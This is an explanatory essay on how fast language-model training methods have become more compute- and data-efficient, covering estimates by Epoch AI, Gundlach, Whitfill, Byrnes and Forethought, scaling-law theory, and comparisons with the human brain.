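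In June 2026, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues) raised the saving to 12.9. The method saves a copy of one model every two passes, rather than training each member of the ensemble from scratch. After each save, it raises the learning rate sharply so that the model moves to a different solution. After a warm-up period, each new copy also learns from the previous one by distillation. The method uses a small set of text kept out of training to decide how much weight each copy gets. With 56 passes, this did as well as eight separate models trained for 256 passes in total.

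| Method | Total passes | Loss | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 |
| q0, longer run | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 |

The result in the last row took nearly four times as much training as the one above it for a small further gain. Each model in the contest has 1.8 billion parameters, so 960 passes require at least 10²¹ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues used that much compute to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about 60 billion tokens. The Slowrun methods therefore waste a large amount of compute when fresh text is available, and are better only for a developer who has run out of text.

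Developers had little reason to look for such savings earlier. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) notes that the usual scaling rules assume unlimited data, in which case regularisation (measures against memorising, such as weight decay) and ensembles matter much less. Both were standard when data sets were small. They gave such large savings so quickly that current methods seem to have been far from optimal in their use of text, at least in small experiments. Kim's team trained models from scratch on data sets of at most 1.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text in the longer DataComp-LM run. Their fitted curves predict that the saving will stay about the same with more text, but the team calls that analysis preliminary.

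## How fast methods have improved, and what explains the gains

The savings described so far come from separate experiments on individual inventions. To measure how fast the whole field is improving, researchers estimate the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Most count better data as well as better algorithms. Their central estimates for language models range from about 1.6 to 20, and they disagree partly over whether the figure measures new inventions at all.

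### Comparing models of equal performance

The simplest way to measure the improvement is to compare the compute used to train two models that perform equally well. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for computer vision in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, using AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as the baseline. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, or about 1.7 times less each year.

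If the older model took C₁ operations, the newer one took C₂, and t years passed between them, then

rate = (C₁/C₂)^(1/t)

If a new model matches an old one with a fifth of the compute after 18 months, compute efficiency has improved at a rate of 5^(1/1.5), or 2.9 times a year. The same formula gives nonsense when the gap between models is short. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. The formula gives a rate of 5¹², or 244 million times a year. The two companies probably differed in how well they used their compute, and the formula counts the whole difference as a month of progress.

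Analysts therefore fit a line through several models at each level of performance and take the median across levels. Each line still has only a few points, because most developers no longer publish how much compute they use.

Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU. The scores of other GPT models show roughly how much compute the older approach would have needed to match it. Epoch AI estimates from this that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Over five years that compounds to a factor of about 30 to 3,000, so even a comparison of two well-known models leaves a hundredfold uncertainty.

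Aaron Scher used the same approach in a 2025 analysis of "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. His median estimate was a 16-fold reduction per year, and his overall guess was 20-fold. This rate may not apply to the leading models, because developers who are behind can train on the leaders' outputs.

### Fitting a formula to many models

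The alternative is to fit one formula to many models and use it to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 with 231 language models. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They also estimated that greater scale accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance and new algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

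That study measured prediction of text. Developers care more about what a model can do, but individual benchmarks cover too narrow a range to follow progress for long. GPT-2 would score zero on a hard mathematics test, and a recent model gets nearly everything right on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale with the formula

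score = σ(α(M − H))

Here M is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 0.5. Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough other models' results link those benchmarks.

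They then related capability to training compute F:

M = k·ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute with the method held fixed, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within a generation share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. For compute alone to have the same effect as a year of better methods, ln F would have to rise by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which is about a sixfold increase in compute.

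The estimated rate is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 estimate but found no good reason to exclude it. They also estimated k from every model with known training compute, which gave 0.22 and 2.7 times a year. This rate is probably too low, because later models had both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all the models counts some of the effect of better methods as an effect of compute.

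| Estimate | Method | Improvement per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, vision, 2012–2019 (history) | Equal performance | 1.7 | none given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 (history) | Fitted formula | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted formula | 6 | 1 to 50, across Llama generations |
| Scher, 2025 | Equal performance | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
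| Ho's own guess, February 2026 | Judgment | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| *pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2019–2025 | Small experiments | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 (one standard deviation) |

The rows marked as history end before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval for the 2024 study with updated data and got 1.5 to 64, so the narrow range in the table is probably too confident. Ho's guess is higher than the results of the two studies he led because he tried to allow for post-training, which none of the studies fully covers. Developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training. The main published figure for its gains, a factor of 3 per year, is an informal estimate that an Anthropic policy document gives without explanation.

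The experiments in the last row have the tightest interval but also the narrowest scope. Besides synthetic data, they leave out better tokenizers and improvements that help mainly with long texts. Their result is good evidence about open methods for small models, and a plausible lower bound for the field.

### Whitfill's objection

More data would not necessarily fix the fitted formulas. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much to scale up after seeing how good their methods are. A simplified version of the 2024 formula shows why this matters:

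ln L = constant − β·ln D − γ·(year)

L is the loss and D is the amount of training text. β measures the effect of more text, and γ measures the effect of a year of research. The rate of progress is γ/β, the growth in text that would lower the loss as much as a year of research does. The formula assumes that every lab has equally good methods in a given year.

If instead the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most text, large data sets go with low losses partly because of the better methods. The formula attributes the whole association to the text, so β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. If better methods lead a laboratory to collect less text, text looks less useful than it is, so β comes out too low and the rate too high. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic has much better methods than xAI and can release the leading model with a modest amount of text, so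 it has no reason to collect more.

There is some evidence for the second kind of error. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, where this bias can't arise, but it was about 0.04 in the 2024 study, roughly nine times smaller. If that study overstated the whole rate of progress by the same factor, the compute requirement would halve every six years rather than every eight months.

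Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the true correction is probably smaller. The 0.37 comes from the later refit of Hoffmann's data, and Hoffmann's own value of 0.28 would make the factor seven. More importantly, most of the fits in the 2024 study left out the irreducible loss. This omission lowers β and γ in the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes. The study attributed its low β to the large size of the models it covered.

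Whitfill also ran simulations with the data-set sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The formula gave an estimate of 16.5 per cent when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its data set was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on an assumption about how much laboratories differ, which nobody knows. Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating for his paper. The way around it is to run experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each method gets, regardless of any laboratory's strategy.

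### The search for a factor of 22,000

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind to look for the inventions responsible for the gain implied by the 2024 study, a roughly 22,000-fold increase in the efficiency of language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

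Most components made little difference. Normalising the signal before each layer rather than after it gave a 1.87-fold gain. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing word positions, gave a 1.44-fold gain, and SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave a 1.17-fold gain. Switching between common learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, gives a predicted total gain of a factor of 21.7, but the modern Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM at that loss was only a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the components to car parts. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Testing old parts one by one in a modern network therefore makes each of them look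 worse than it was in its own time.

They then included gains that other papers report for improvements they could not test well themselves: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The combined factor was 76, about 1/290 of 22,000.

Scale accounts for most of the shortfall, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues extend their fitted curves to estimate that advantage at a factor of about 77 for 2017 budgets and several hundred for 2023 budgets. Kaplan's rule also wasted more compute in larger runs. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total as follows.

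| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, balanced by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the gains multiply. A tenfold gain counts as a third of a thousandfold total, since three tenfold gains multiply to a thousand. The first two rows together make up 88 per cent. The 2.6 is roughly the product of 2, for mixture-of-experts layers, and 1.33, the combined gain measured for four later refinements of the Transformer.

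On this account, most of the measured progress came from using more compute. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the growing advantage of mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs would look like progress of 63 per cent a year, even with no new inventions. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, all the inventions of the period together may have given a 20-fold gain. Hardware improved more than that over ten years, by about 32-fold if it followed Moore's law.

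Forethought calculated how this affects the annual rate of improvement, using an earlier version of the paper that covered the years to 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when budgets grew as they did in reality, but about every 13 months when the budget was fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the gain at the fixed budget came from the switch to the Transformer, so starting the count in 2018 would give a much longer doubling time.

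The 2024 study's data include models trained with similar compute in different years, which could in principle distinguish the two explanations. If the later models were no better, the fit should have shown no progress. But compute and time were so closely correlated in those data that the results are very noisy, as one commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes.

### How far the reconstruction reaches beyond the data

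The largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million parameters and took about 10¹⁷ operations to train. The reconstruction extrapolates to a budget more than 100,000 times as large, at which nobody has trained an LSTM. When extrapolating that far, a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large error in the result.

Gundlach and colleagues checked this by making the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller. When they kept the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, where they had measurements, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over eleven years. When they changed the slope and left the rest of the formula alone, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. That range exaggerates the uncertainty, because those curves no longer pass through the measured losses.

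The statistical error in the slopes is tiny, at most 0.001. The larger worry is that few people have tuned large LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage at large budgets.

The version that Epoch AI described in February 2026 put the total at over 20,000, apparently enough to explain the whole 22,000. The current version puts it at 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one was for budgets near 10²³ operations. The remaining gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions, an error in the slope, or an error in the 22,000, to which Whitfill's objection applies. Even if the reconstruction had matched the 22,000 exactly, that would not have confirmed either figure.

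The small-scale result, that all the tested changes together gained less than a factor of ten, is much firmer because it was measured. The two scale-dependent changes also kept their large share of the gains under every variation of the slope that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

But scale can't be the whole explanation for recent years. Ho notes that models improved a lot in the year before his post although training compute hardly grew, and he thinks better data is the likelier cause. Better data would also help explain how DeepSeek-V3 could be so much more efficient than GPT-2 when the two networks are not very different. They came out almost six years apart, so at Ho's own guess of a tenfold gain each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be nearly a million times as efficient. He finds it plausible that data and scale together explain most of this gain but isn't convinced that their effects add up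 to one that large.

### Byrnes and Amodei

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* because three well-known estimates agreed suspiciously well. The 2024 study found a halving time of 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a gain of about 4 times a year. A different paper by Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes argues that these estimates measure different things and agree by accident.

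Byrnes accepts the figure for running costs and attributes it mostly to distillation. A commenter objected that distillation should give one large saving when developers first adopt it and nothing afterwards. Byrnes replied that a student model of fixed size gets better whenever its teacher model does, so the saving continues as long as the largest models improve.

On the 8-month figure, he follows Gundlach and colleagues. Their results fit his guess that methods have improved at most tenfold since 2018, not counting the gains from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

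Amodei's guess is harder to reconcile with that. He wrote in 2025 that every leading laboratory regularly finds "compute multipliers", which are often around 1.2, sometimes around 2 and occasionally around 10. A 2020 paper from his team had put the combined effect at 1.68 times a year, and he guessed that it had since risen to about 4. Amodei had worked on Transformer language models for at least seven years, and a yearly gain of 4 times would compound to about 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes allows for slower progress in the early years but thinks Amodei must mean a total of at least 3,000. Three multipliers of 10 would already make 1,000. Byrnes cannot find anything like that much progress in the published methods.

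His explanation is that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its processors' capacity. It buys more processors, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40 per cent. Its engineers then write better code, a gain of 1.5 times that only restores utilisation to 60 per cent. If an analyst counts the new processors as growth in compute and the 1.5 as progress in methods, multiplying the two overstates the total gain.

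Published figures support part of this. One of Byrnes's commenters compiled the percentage of processor capacity that large training runs used. It was 30 per cent for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55 for ByteDance's MegaScale in 2024 and 39 for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Over those six years, engineers' difficult work on this code mostly kept the percentage from falling as clusters grew.

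Amodei's figure can also be read as a more modest claim. He gave it as the rate in 2025, not the average since 2018, and progress may have sped up because laboratories employ far more researchers than they used to. Byrnes doubts that the extra researchers made much difference, because the easiest discoveries should have come early. The figure may also include cheaper hardware, since Amodei's examples are in dollars rather than operations and he remarks that the older figure of 1.68 leaves out hardware. If his figure of 4 does include it, and hardware gets about 30 per cent cheaper a year, better methods account for a factor of about 3.

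I don't think Byrnes's argument settles the matter. He can only add up what laboratories have published, while Amodei has seen unpublished methods and data. But Amodei runs a company that benefits from a reputation for rapid progress, and he gave no breakdown of his guess that anyone could check.

### What a cheaper GPT-2 implies

Byrnes checked his account against the 600-fold drop in training cost from GPT-2 to Karpathy's nanochat. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000, while nanochat takes three hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Spreading Byrnes's four factors over the seven years between GPT-2 and nanochat gives an annual rate for each.

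| Source of the saving | Over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Faster code | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Learning procedure | 5 | 1.26 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| All four | 600 | 2.49 |
| All except hardware | 100 | 1.93 |

Excluding hardware improvements, the saving is a little under twofold a year. This is below most estimates for language models, including the 2024 study's 2.8, and far below Ho's guess of 10. Some of the difference is expected, because GPT-2 was small by later standards, so methods whose benefits grow with compute could help only a little.

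The four factors are guesses. One commenter doubted that code contributed a large factor, because Google's chips typically run closer to full capacity than Nvidia's. If the commenter is right, the learning procedure or the data must have contributed more. The choice of test also makes the data count for more, because nanochat was trained on web pages selected for their educational value and the test covers reasoning and knowledge.

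### Soon near a ceiling, or thousands of person-years away

Byrnes was interested in these numbers because of an older dispute. One view is that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best result their data and hardware allow, barring a paradigm shift to a different kind of approach. The other is that any approach leaves room for a great many improvements, which together are worth orders of magnitude but take many thousands of person-years to find.

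Byrnes leans towards the first view and "vaguely" associates it with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The 2018 passage he quotes from Christiano makes a somewhat different claim. Christiano imagined giving able graduate students from 1990 a large budget and the computers, software and data of 2017. He thought they would soon come close to the state of the art, and that 20 good students could plausibly do it in three years. That would be 60 person-years to rediscover most of what the field had learned in 27 years. The claim implies that hardware and data had held the field back more than a lack of ideas. It doesn't imply that the methods of 2017 were close to the best possible, since the students might miss much better methods that everyone else had missed too. Christiano also made no exception for paradigm shifts, as Byrnes acknowledges, so on that point he went further than the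 view Byrnes describes.

Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first view, if his accounting is right, though he doesn't regard that history as strong evidence. The results on architecture and optimizers fit that view fairly well, since years of work on the Transformer's components and on new optimizers gained little. The 44-fold saving in computer vision fits less well, because researchers were still making large gains on a single task after seven years.

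The gains from data also support the second view. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a twelvefold gain from better open data sets, and that gain came from many successive improvements in how people collected and filtered web pages. Byrnes treats data as separate from the learning algorithm. Someone who counts it as part of the training method will find the second view more convincing, and will probably expect more gains from the same kind of work.

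The exception for paradigm shifts makes the first view easier to defend but less informative about how much methods can still improve. The LSTM seemed hard to improve until the Transformer replaced it. Present methods could likewise be close to the best possible version of the Transformer but far from the best possible method. The record since 2012 contains only one shift of that size, too few to estimate how often they happen.

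## How far away the best possible method may be

In some fields, a proof can show how much improvement remains possible, which the record of past inventions can't. BubbleSort, a method from 1956, needs up to about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items. QuickSort, from 1959, needs about 25 million on average, and a short counting argument proves that no method based on comparisons can average fewer than about 18.5 million. Sorting by comparison therefore came close to its limit within three years. The sceptical forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* uses sorting to suggest that the largest gains in training methods also came first. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for training, so researchers rely on theories of why scaling laws have the shape they do, and on comparisons with the human brain.

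### What sets the slope of a scaling law

Some theories imply that the data alone determines the exponents α and β in Hoffmann's formula. If so, a new method could shift the curve but not make it steeper.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, treat learning as filling the gaps between known examples. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the angle, the lighting and the shape of the subject. Call the number of these ways d. When D examples cover a space of d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the true function is smooth and the network approximates it with straight pieces, the error grows with the square of the distance, and the loss with the square of the error:

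L − E ∝ D^(−4/d)

If d were 14, the exponent would be 0.29, about the same as Hoffmann's β. That match proves little, because text has no agreed dimension. But when the team trained networks on artificial data of known dimension, the exponent fell as d rose, roughly as predicted.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that a model learns many separate facts and skills. Closing a bracket is useful in many documents, while the date of a minor battle might come up in one in a million. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(1+α), and the model learns the common ones first. After n skills, the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones and is proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, the loss falls as N^−α. Adding text helps less than adding parameters, because the model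 has to see each skill a certain number of times to learn it. From D tokens it can learn a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Hoffmann's α of 0.34 would give a β of 0.25, not far from the fitted 0.28.

Even if the data does fix the exponents, there could be a lot of room for improvement. Halving the part of the loss above E takes about 90 times as much compute, so a method that halved it at every scale would have a gain of about 90. A method that removed nine tenths of it would have a gain of about 3 million. By comparison, if a method started level with the old one but had a curve a third steeper, then after a millionfold increase in compute it would match old-method runs that used only 100 times as much compute.

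Under these theories, a method could also change the slope. In Bahri's account, a network that automatically treats a shifted picture as the same picture doesn't have to learn about horizontal and vertical position, which removes two dimensions. Going from 14 to 12 would raise the exponent from 0.29 to 0.33. In Michaud's account, a developer who could supply every skill equally often would raise the data exponent from 0.25 to 0.34. Nobody knows how to do this for language, although writing synthetic examples of rare skills is a step towards it.

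Choosing examples can have a much larger effect. Suppose a learner has to find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labelled as above or below it. With 1,000 random examples, the two nearest the threshold leave a gap of about 0.002. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining gap needs only nine examples to narrow it that far. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar result for a simple classifier that picks the most informative examples from a large pool. In the best case, its error falls exponentially with the number of examples it keeps. In the paper's experiments, the error of image classifiers also fell faster than a power law over the dataset sizes tested.

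For this to continue, the developer has to keep an ever smaller share of an ever larger pool, and scoring the pool takes compute. Scoring a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. A developer who scores every token with a model of the same size and keeps one in ten uses more than four times as many operations per kept token as one who trains without scoring. A much smaller scoring model would avoid most of that extra compute but might choose worse examples.

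In theory, the optimizer can change the slope too. When a loss is steep in a few directions and nearly flat in many others, plain gradient descent learns roughly the directions whose steepness is above 1/t after t steps. Accelerated descent uses momentum to build up speed along the flat directions, so it reaches those above 1/t². If the plain method's loss falls as t^−s, the accelerated method's can fall as t^−2s. Real training uses small random batches, whose noise usually spoils this advantage.

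In *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary momentum had the same scaling exponents as stochastic gradient descent in a simplified model of training, while a version that adapts its momentum settings to the model's size had better ones. The adapted version also had a steeper scaling curve when they trained LSTMs on text. Their baseline was stochastic gradient descent, so this is only weak evidence that anyone can beat AdamW's exponent in a large Transformer.

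Gundlach and colleagues measured different exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer, which also counts against the strict claim that the data alone determines the slope. The weaker claim that most changes to a method don't affect the slope is more plausible. The theories explain why changes to the slope are rare but don't rule them out.

### What the irreducible loss limits

The irreducible loss E limits how well a language model can predict a particular kind of text, but not how good the model can become. Much of this loss comes from choices nobody could foresee, such as the name a novelist gives a character, and guessing such names better would not make a model more useful.

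A model's abilities can also grow a lot while its loss hardly changes. If one token in 10,000 is the result of a hard step of reasoning, and a better model raises its probability for the right token from 10 to 90 per cent, the average loss falls by (ln 9)/10,000, or about 0.0002. Published estimates of E differ by more than a thousand times that amount. With Hoffmann's constants, a balanced run of 10²⁸ operations would reach a loss of 1.744, so even the best possible method could lower the loss by only another 0.054, and nobody knows how much that would improve a model's abilities.

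This floor doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because it rewards success at a task. A chess program that only learned to predict human moves would play roughly as well as the humans it copied, but programs that learn by playing against themselves are far stronger.

### A human lifetime of learning

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives the most detailed estimate of how much room for improvement remains, using the brain as its starting point. It estimates the distance to the effective limit, beyond which no method could use given hardware more efficiently. Davidson and Houlden measure this distance from when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company, so any gains made before then are additional.

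Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations, which a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform in about 30 years (9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). They assume that training the AI takes 10²⁸ operations and that the trained AI does as much useful work per operation as a human expert. On these figures, training the AI takes 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, or four orders of magnitude more. Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden give a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

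The assumption about useful work is reasonable. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10²⁸ operations would suit a model with about 9 trillion parameters, which uses 1.8 × 10¹³ operations per token. At that rate, the 10¹⁵ operations the brain does in a second would produce about 55 tokens.

The 10²⁸ figure is harder to defend, because nobody has trained an AI that can replace every researcher. Five months earlier, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) made the same comparison with a run of 10²⁹ operations, its guess for GPT-6, and got a gap of five orders of magnitude. The gap grows with the size of the assumed run, even though that assumption adds no information about methods. If a developer automated research with a run of 10²⁶ operations, the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

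### From the brain to the effective limit

The brain is not the best possible learner either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and give a range for each. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with more cautious values.

| Source of improvement | Their range | Basis | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training catches up with human learning | 100 to 1,000,000 | Assumed training run, rough figure for the brain | 100 |
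| Enough data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | Chinchilla formula applied to the brain | 1 |
| Only relevant material | 3 to 10 | Hours of study in a day | 3 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 | Guess | 3 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | Guess | 3 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | Guess | 1 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | Guess | 1 |
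| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | Guess | 1 |

The row on relevant material is there because even an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on it, and also learns history and poetry. Better material would include lessons by outstanding teachers and, eventually, demonstrations of superhuman work. The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and synapses that can respond only to nearby activity, whereas backpropagation adjusts a whole network at once. A better learning algorithm could be far longer than the brain's, which must fit in a genome of about 10⁹ bits. Coordination could improve if AI systems exchanged their internal numbers directly instead of using language.

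The low ends of the seven ranges below the first row multiply to about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude, and the high ends to nearly 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden considered 14 orders of magnitude extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they reduced the range to 4 to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for catching up with human learning gives a total of 6 to 16, which they use in a simulation of AI systems improving their own software.

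They describe much of this as guesswork. The low end is less cautious than it looks, because six of the ranges start at 3, and multiplying those minimums gives a gain of about 700 that nobody has measured. Current training methods also have some of the listed advantages already, including backpropagation, weights shared between positions in a text, and written material that is far denser than everyday experience. If the research AI still needs 10,000 times as much compute as a person, either those advantages are worth little or the rest of the method is even further behind the brain.

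The largest range rests on the most explicit calculation. Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, which they treat as parameters, and receives 10⁹ data points, one for each second of 30 years. By the Chinchilla rule, that is far too little data for so large a network. In Hoffmann's formula for loss, the size term would be 0.007 and the data term 1.24. A training run that balanced size and data could reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 47,000 times fewer than the 6 × 10²³ that the training-compute formula gives for the brain. That ratio is close to the 4.5 orders of magnitude that Tamay Besiroglu calculated for the paper.

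But the balanced model would have only 250 million parameters and be trained on only 8 billion tokens of text, which a single modern processor could do in less than a day. If the formula applied to the brain, a person would have learned no more than that model. The brain evidently learns much more from each data point than Hoffmann's Transformers did. Reducing the constant B tenfold to allow for this lowers the possible saving from a factor of 47,000 to about 70. Davidson and Houlden note that the brain's optimal balance may be completely different from Chinchilla's.

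The cautious column therefore includes no factor for the lack of data. It also leaves out coordination, which makes teams more productive but doesn't make training more efficient. Human variation, physical constraints and a better algorithm all express the same possibility, that the brain's design could improve, so the column includes only one of them. It uses the low end of the published range for the comparison with human learning. The product is 2,700, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. Methods would improve by that much in less than eight years at the 2.8-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. If AI training were already as efficient as human learning, only a factor of 27 would be left.

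Davidson and Houlden's total measures how much more capable an AI could become with the same amount of compute. By their estimate, a run of 10²⁸ operations with the best possible method would match a run of between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ with the methods of the time. They don't claim that anyone could train the same AI with 10¹⁶ times fewer operations, which is about as many as a phone performs in a second. Nobody will ever carry out a run of 10⁴⁴ operations to check the upper figure, and the older methods might stop improving long before that point.

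They cite the historical record as a reason for scepticism. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and Epoch AI found no examples of much larger gains over any period. A gain of sixteen orders of magnitude would require repeating that hundredfold improvement eight times.

### Whether the comparison with the brain is fair

A reader of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* objected that people learn from far fewer examples than language models, and said this proves that more efficient methods exist. The post's author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, replied that evolution may have pre-trained the brain, since many animals function well from their first day. A person's lifetime of learning might then resemble fine-tuning an existing model, which takes relatively little computation. If so, the estimate of 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime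 leaves out most of the training. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting AI put the computation in all nervous systems over evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ operations.

The size of the genome limits this objection. The genome has 10⁹ bits and the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, so evolution can pass on only one bit for every 100,000 connections, which is too little to store anything like a trained network. Writing is also too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for it in much detail. A child mainly inherits a brain layout, some instincts and a way of learning, which are closer to a training method than to pre-training. Developers don't count the work of inventing the Transformer as part of training each one. On this view, the brain still shows that an efficient method exists, but finding it might take an enormous search.

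The figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is also uncertain. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power multiplies the number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by the signals each one receives per second (0.1 to 1) and the operations needed to imitate each signal's effect (1 to 100), which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The forum post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues for modestly lower values and treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what a human-level AI needs. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* mentions that some neuroscientists think the branches of a single neuron do much of the computing, which is a reason for higher values.

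Over 30 years, Carlsmith's range gives 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. If the AI's training is fixed at 10²⁸ operations, the gap is two to six orders of magnitude, the same range Davidson and Houlden use. That range doesn't account for uncertainty about the AI's training. If training could take anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, the gap could be anywhere from zero to eight orders of magnitude.

People making this comparison can also confuse data efficiency with compute efficiency. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen 15,000 times as many data points as a person, if we count one per second of life. But the brain spends about 10¹⁵ operations on each data point, about 2,400 times the model's 4.2 × 10¹¹. In total, the model used 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, only about six times as many as the person.

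Some of the brain's advantage with data may therefore come from using more computation on each experience. The Slowrun contestants similarly used much more compute so they could train on less text. The model in this example can't do everything an adult can, so the real gap in compute is more than sixfold. Nobody can measure it properly until some AI matches human researchers, and the size of the gap will then depend on how that AI was trained.

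### Limits on chips and energy

Forethought's essay on physical limits estimates software and hardware improvements separately. For software, it adds Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to the gap of five for GPT-6 and takes the midpoint, about 12, so its figure is not independent evidence. The hardware estimates start from physics and energy supplies.

| Improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
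|---|---|---|
| Better chips of the current kind | about 2 | Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold gain in operations per joule |
| The best irreversible chips | about 6 | Landauer's limit |
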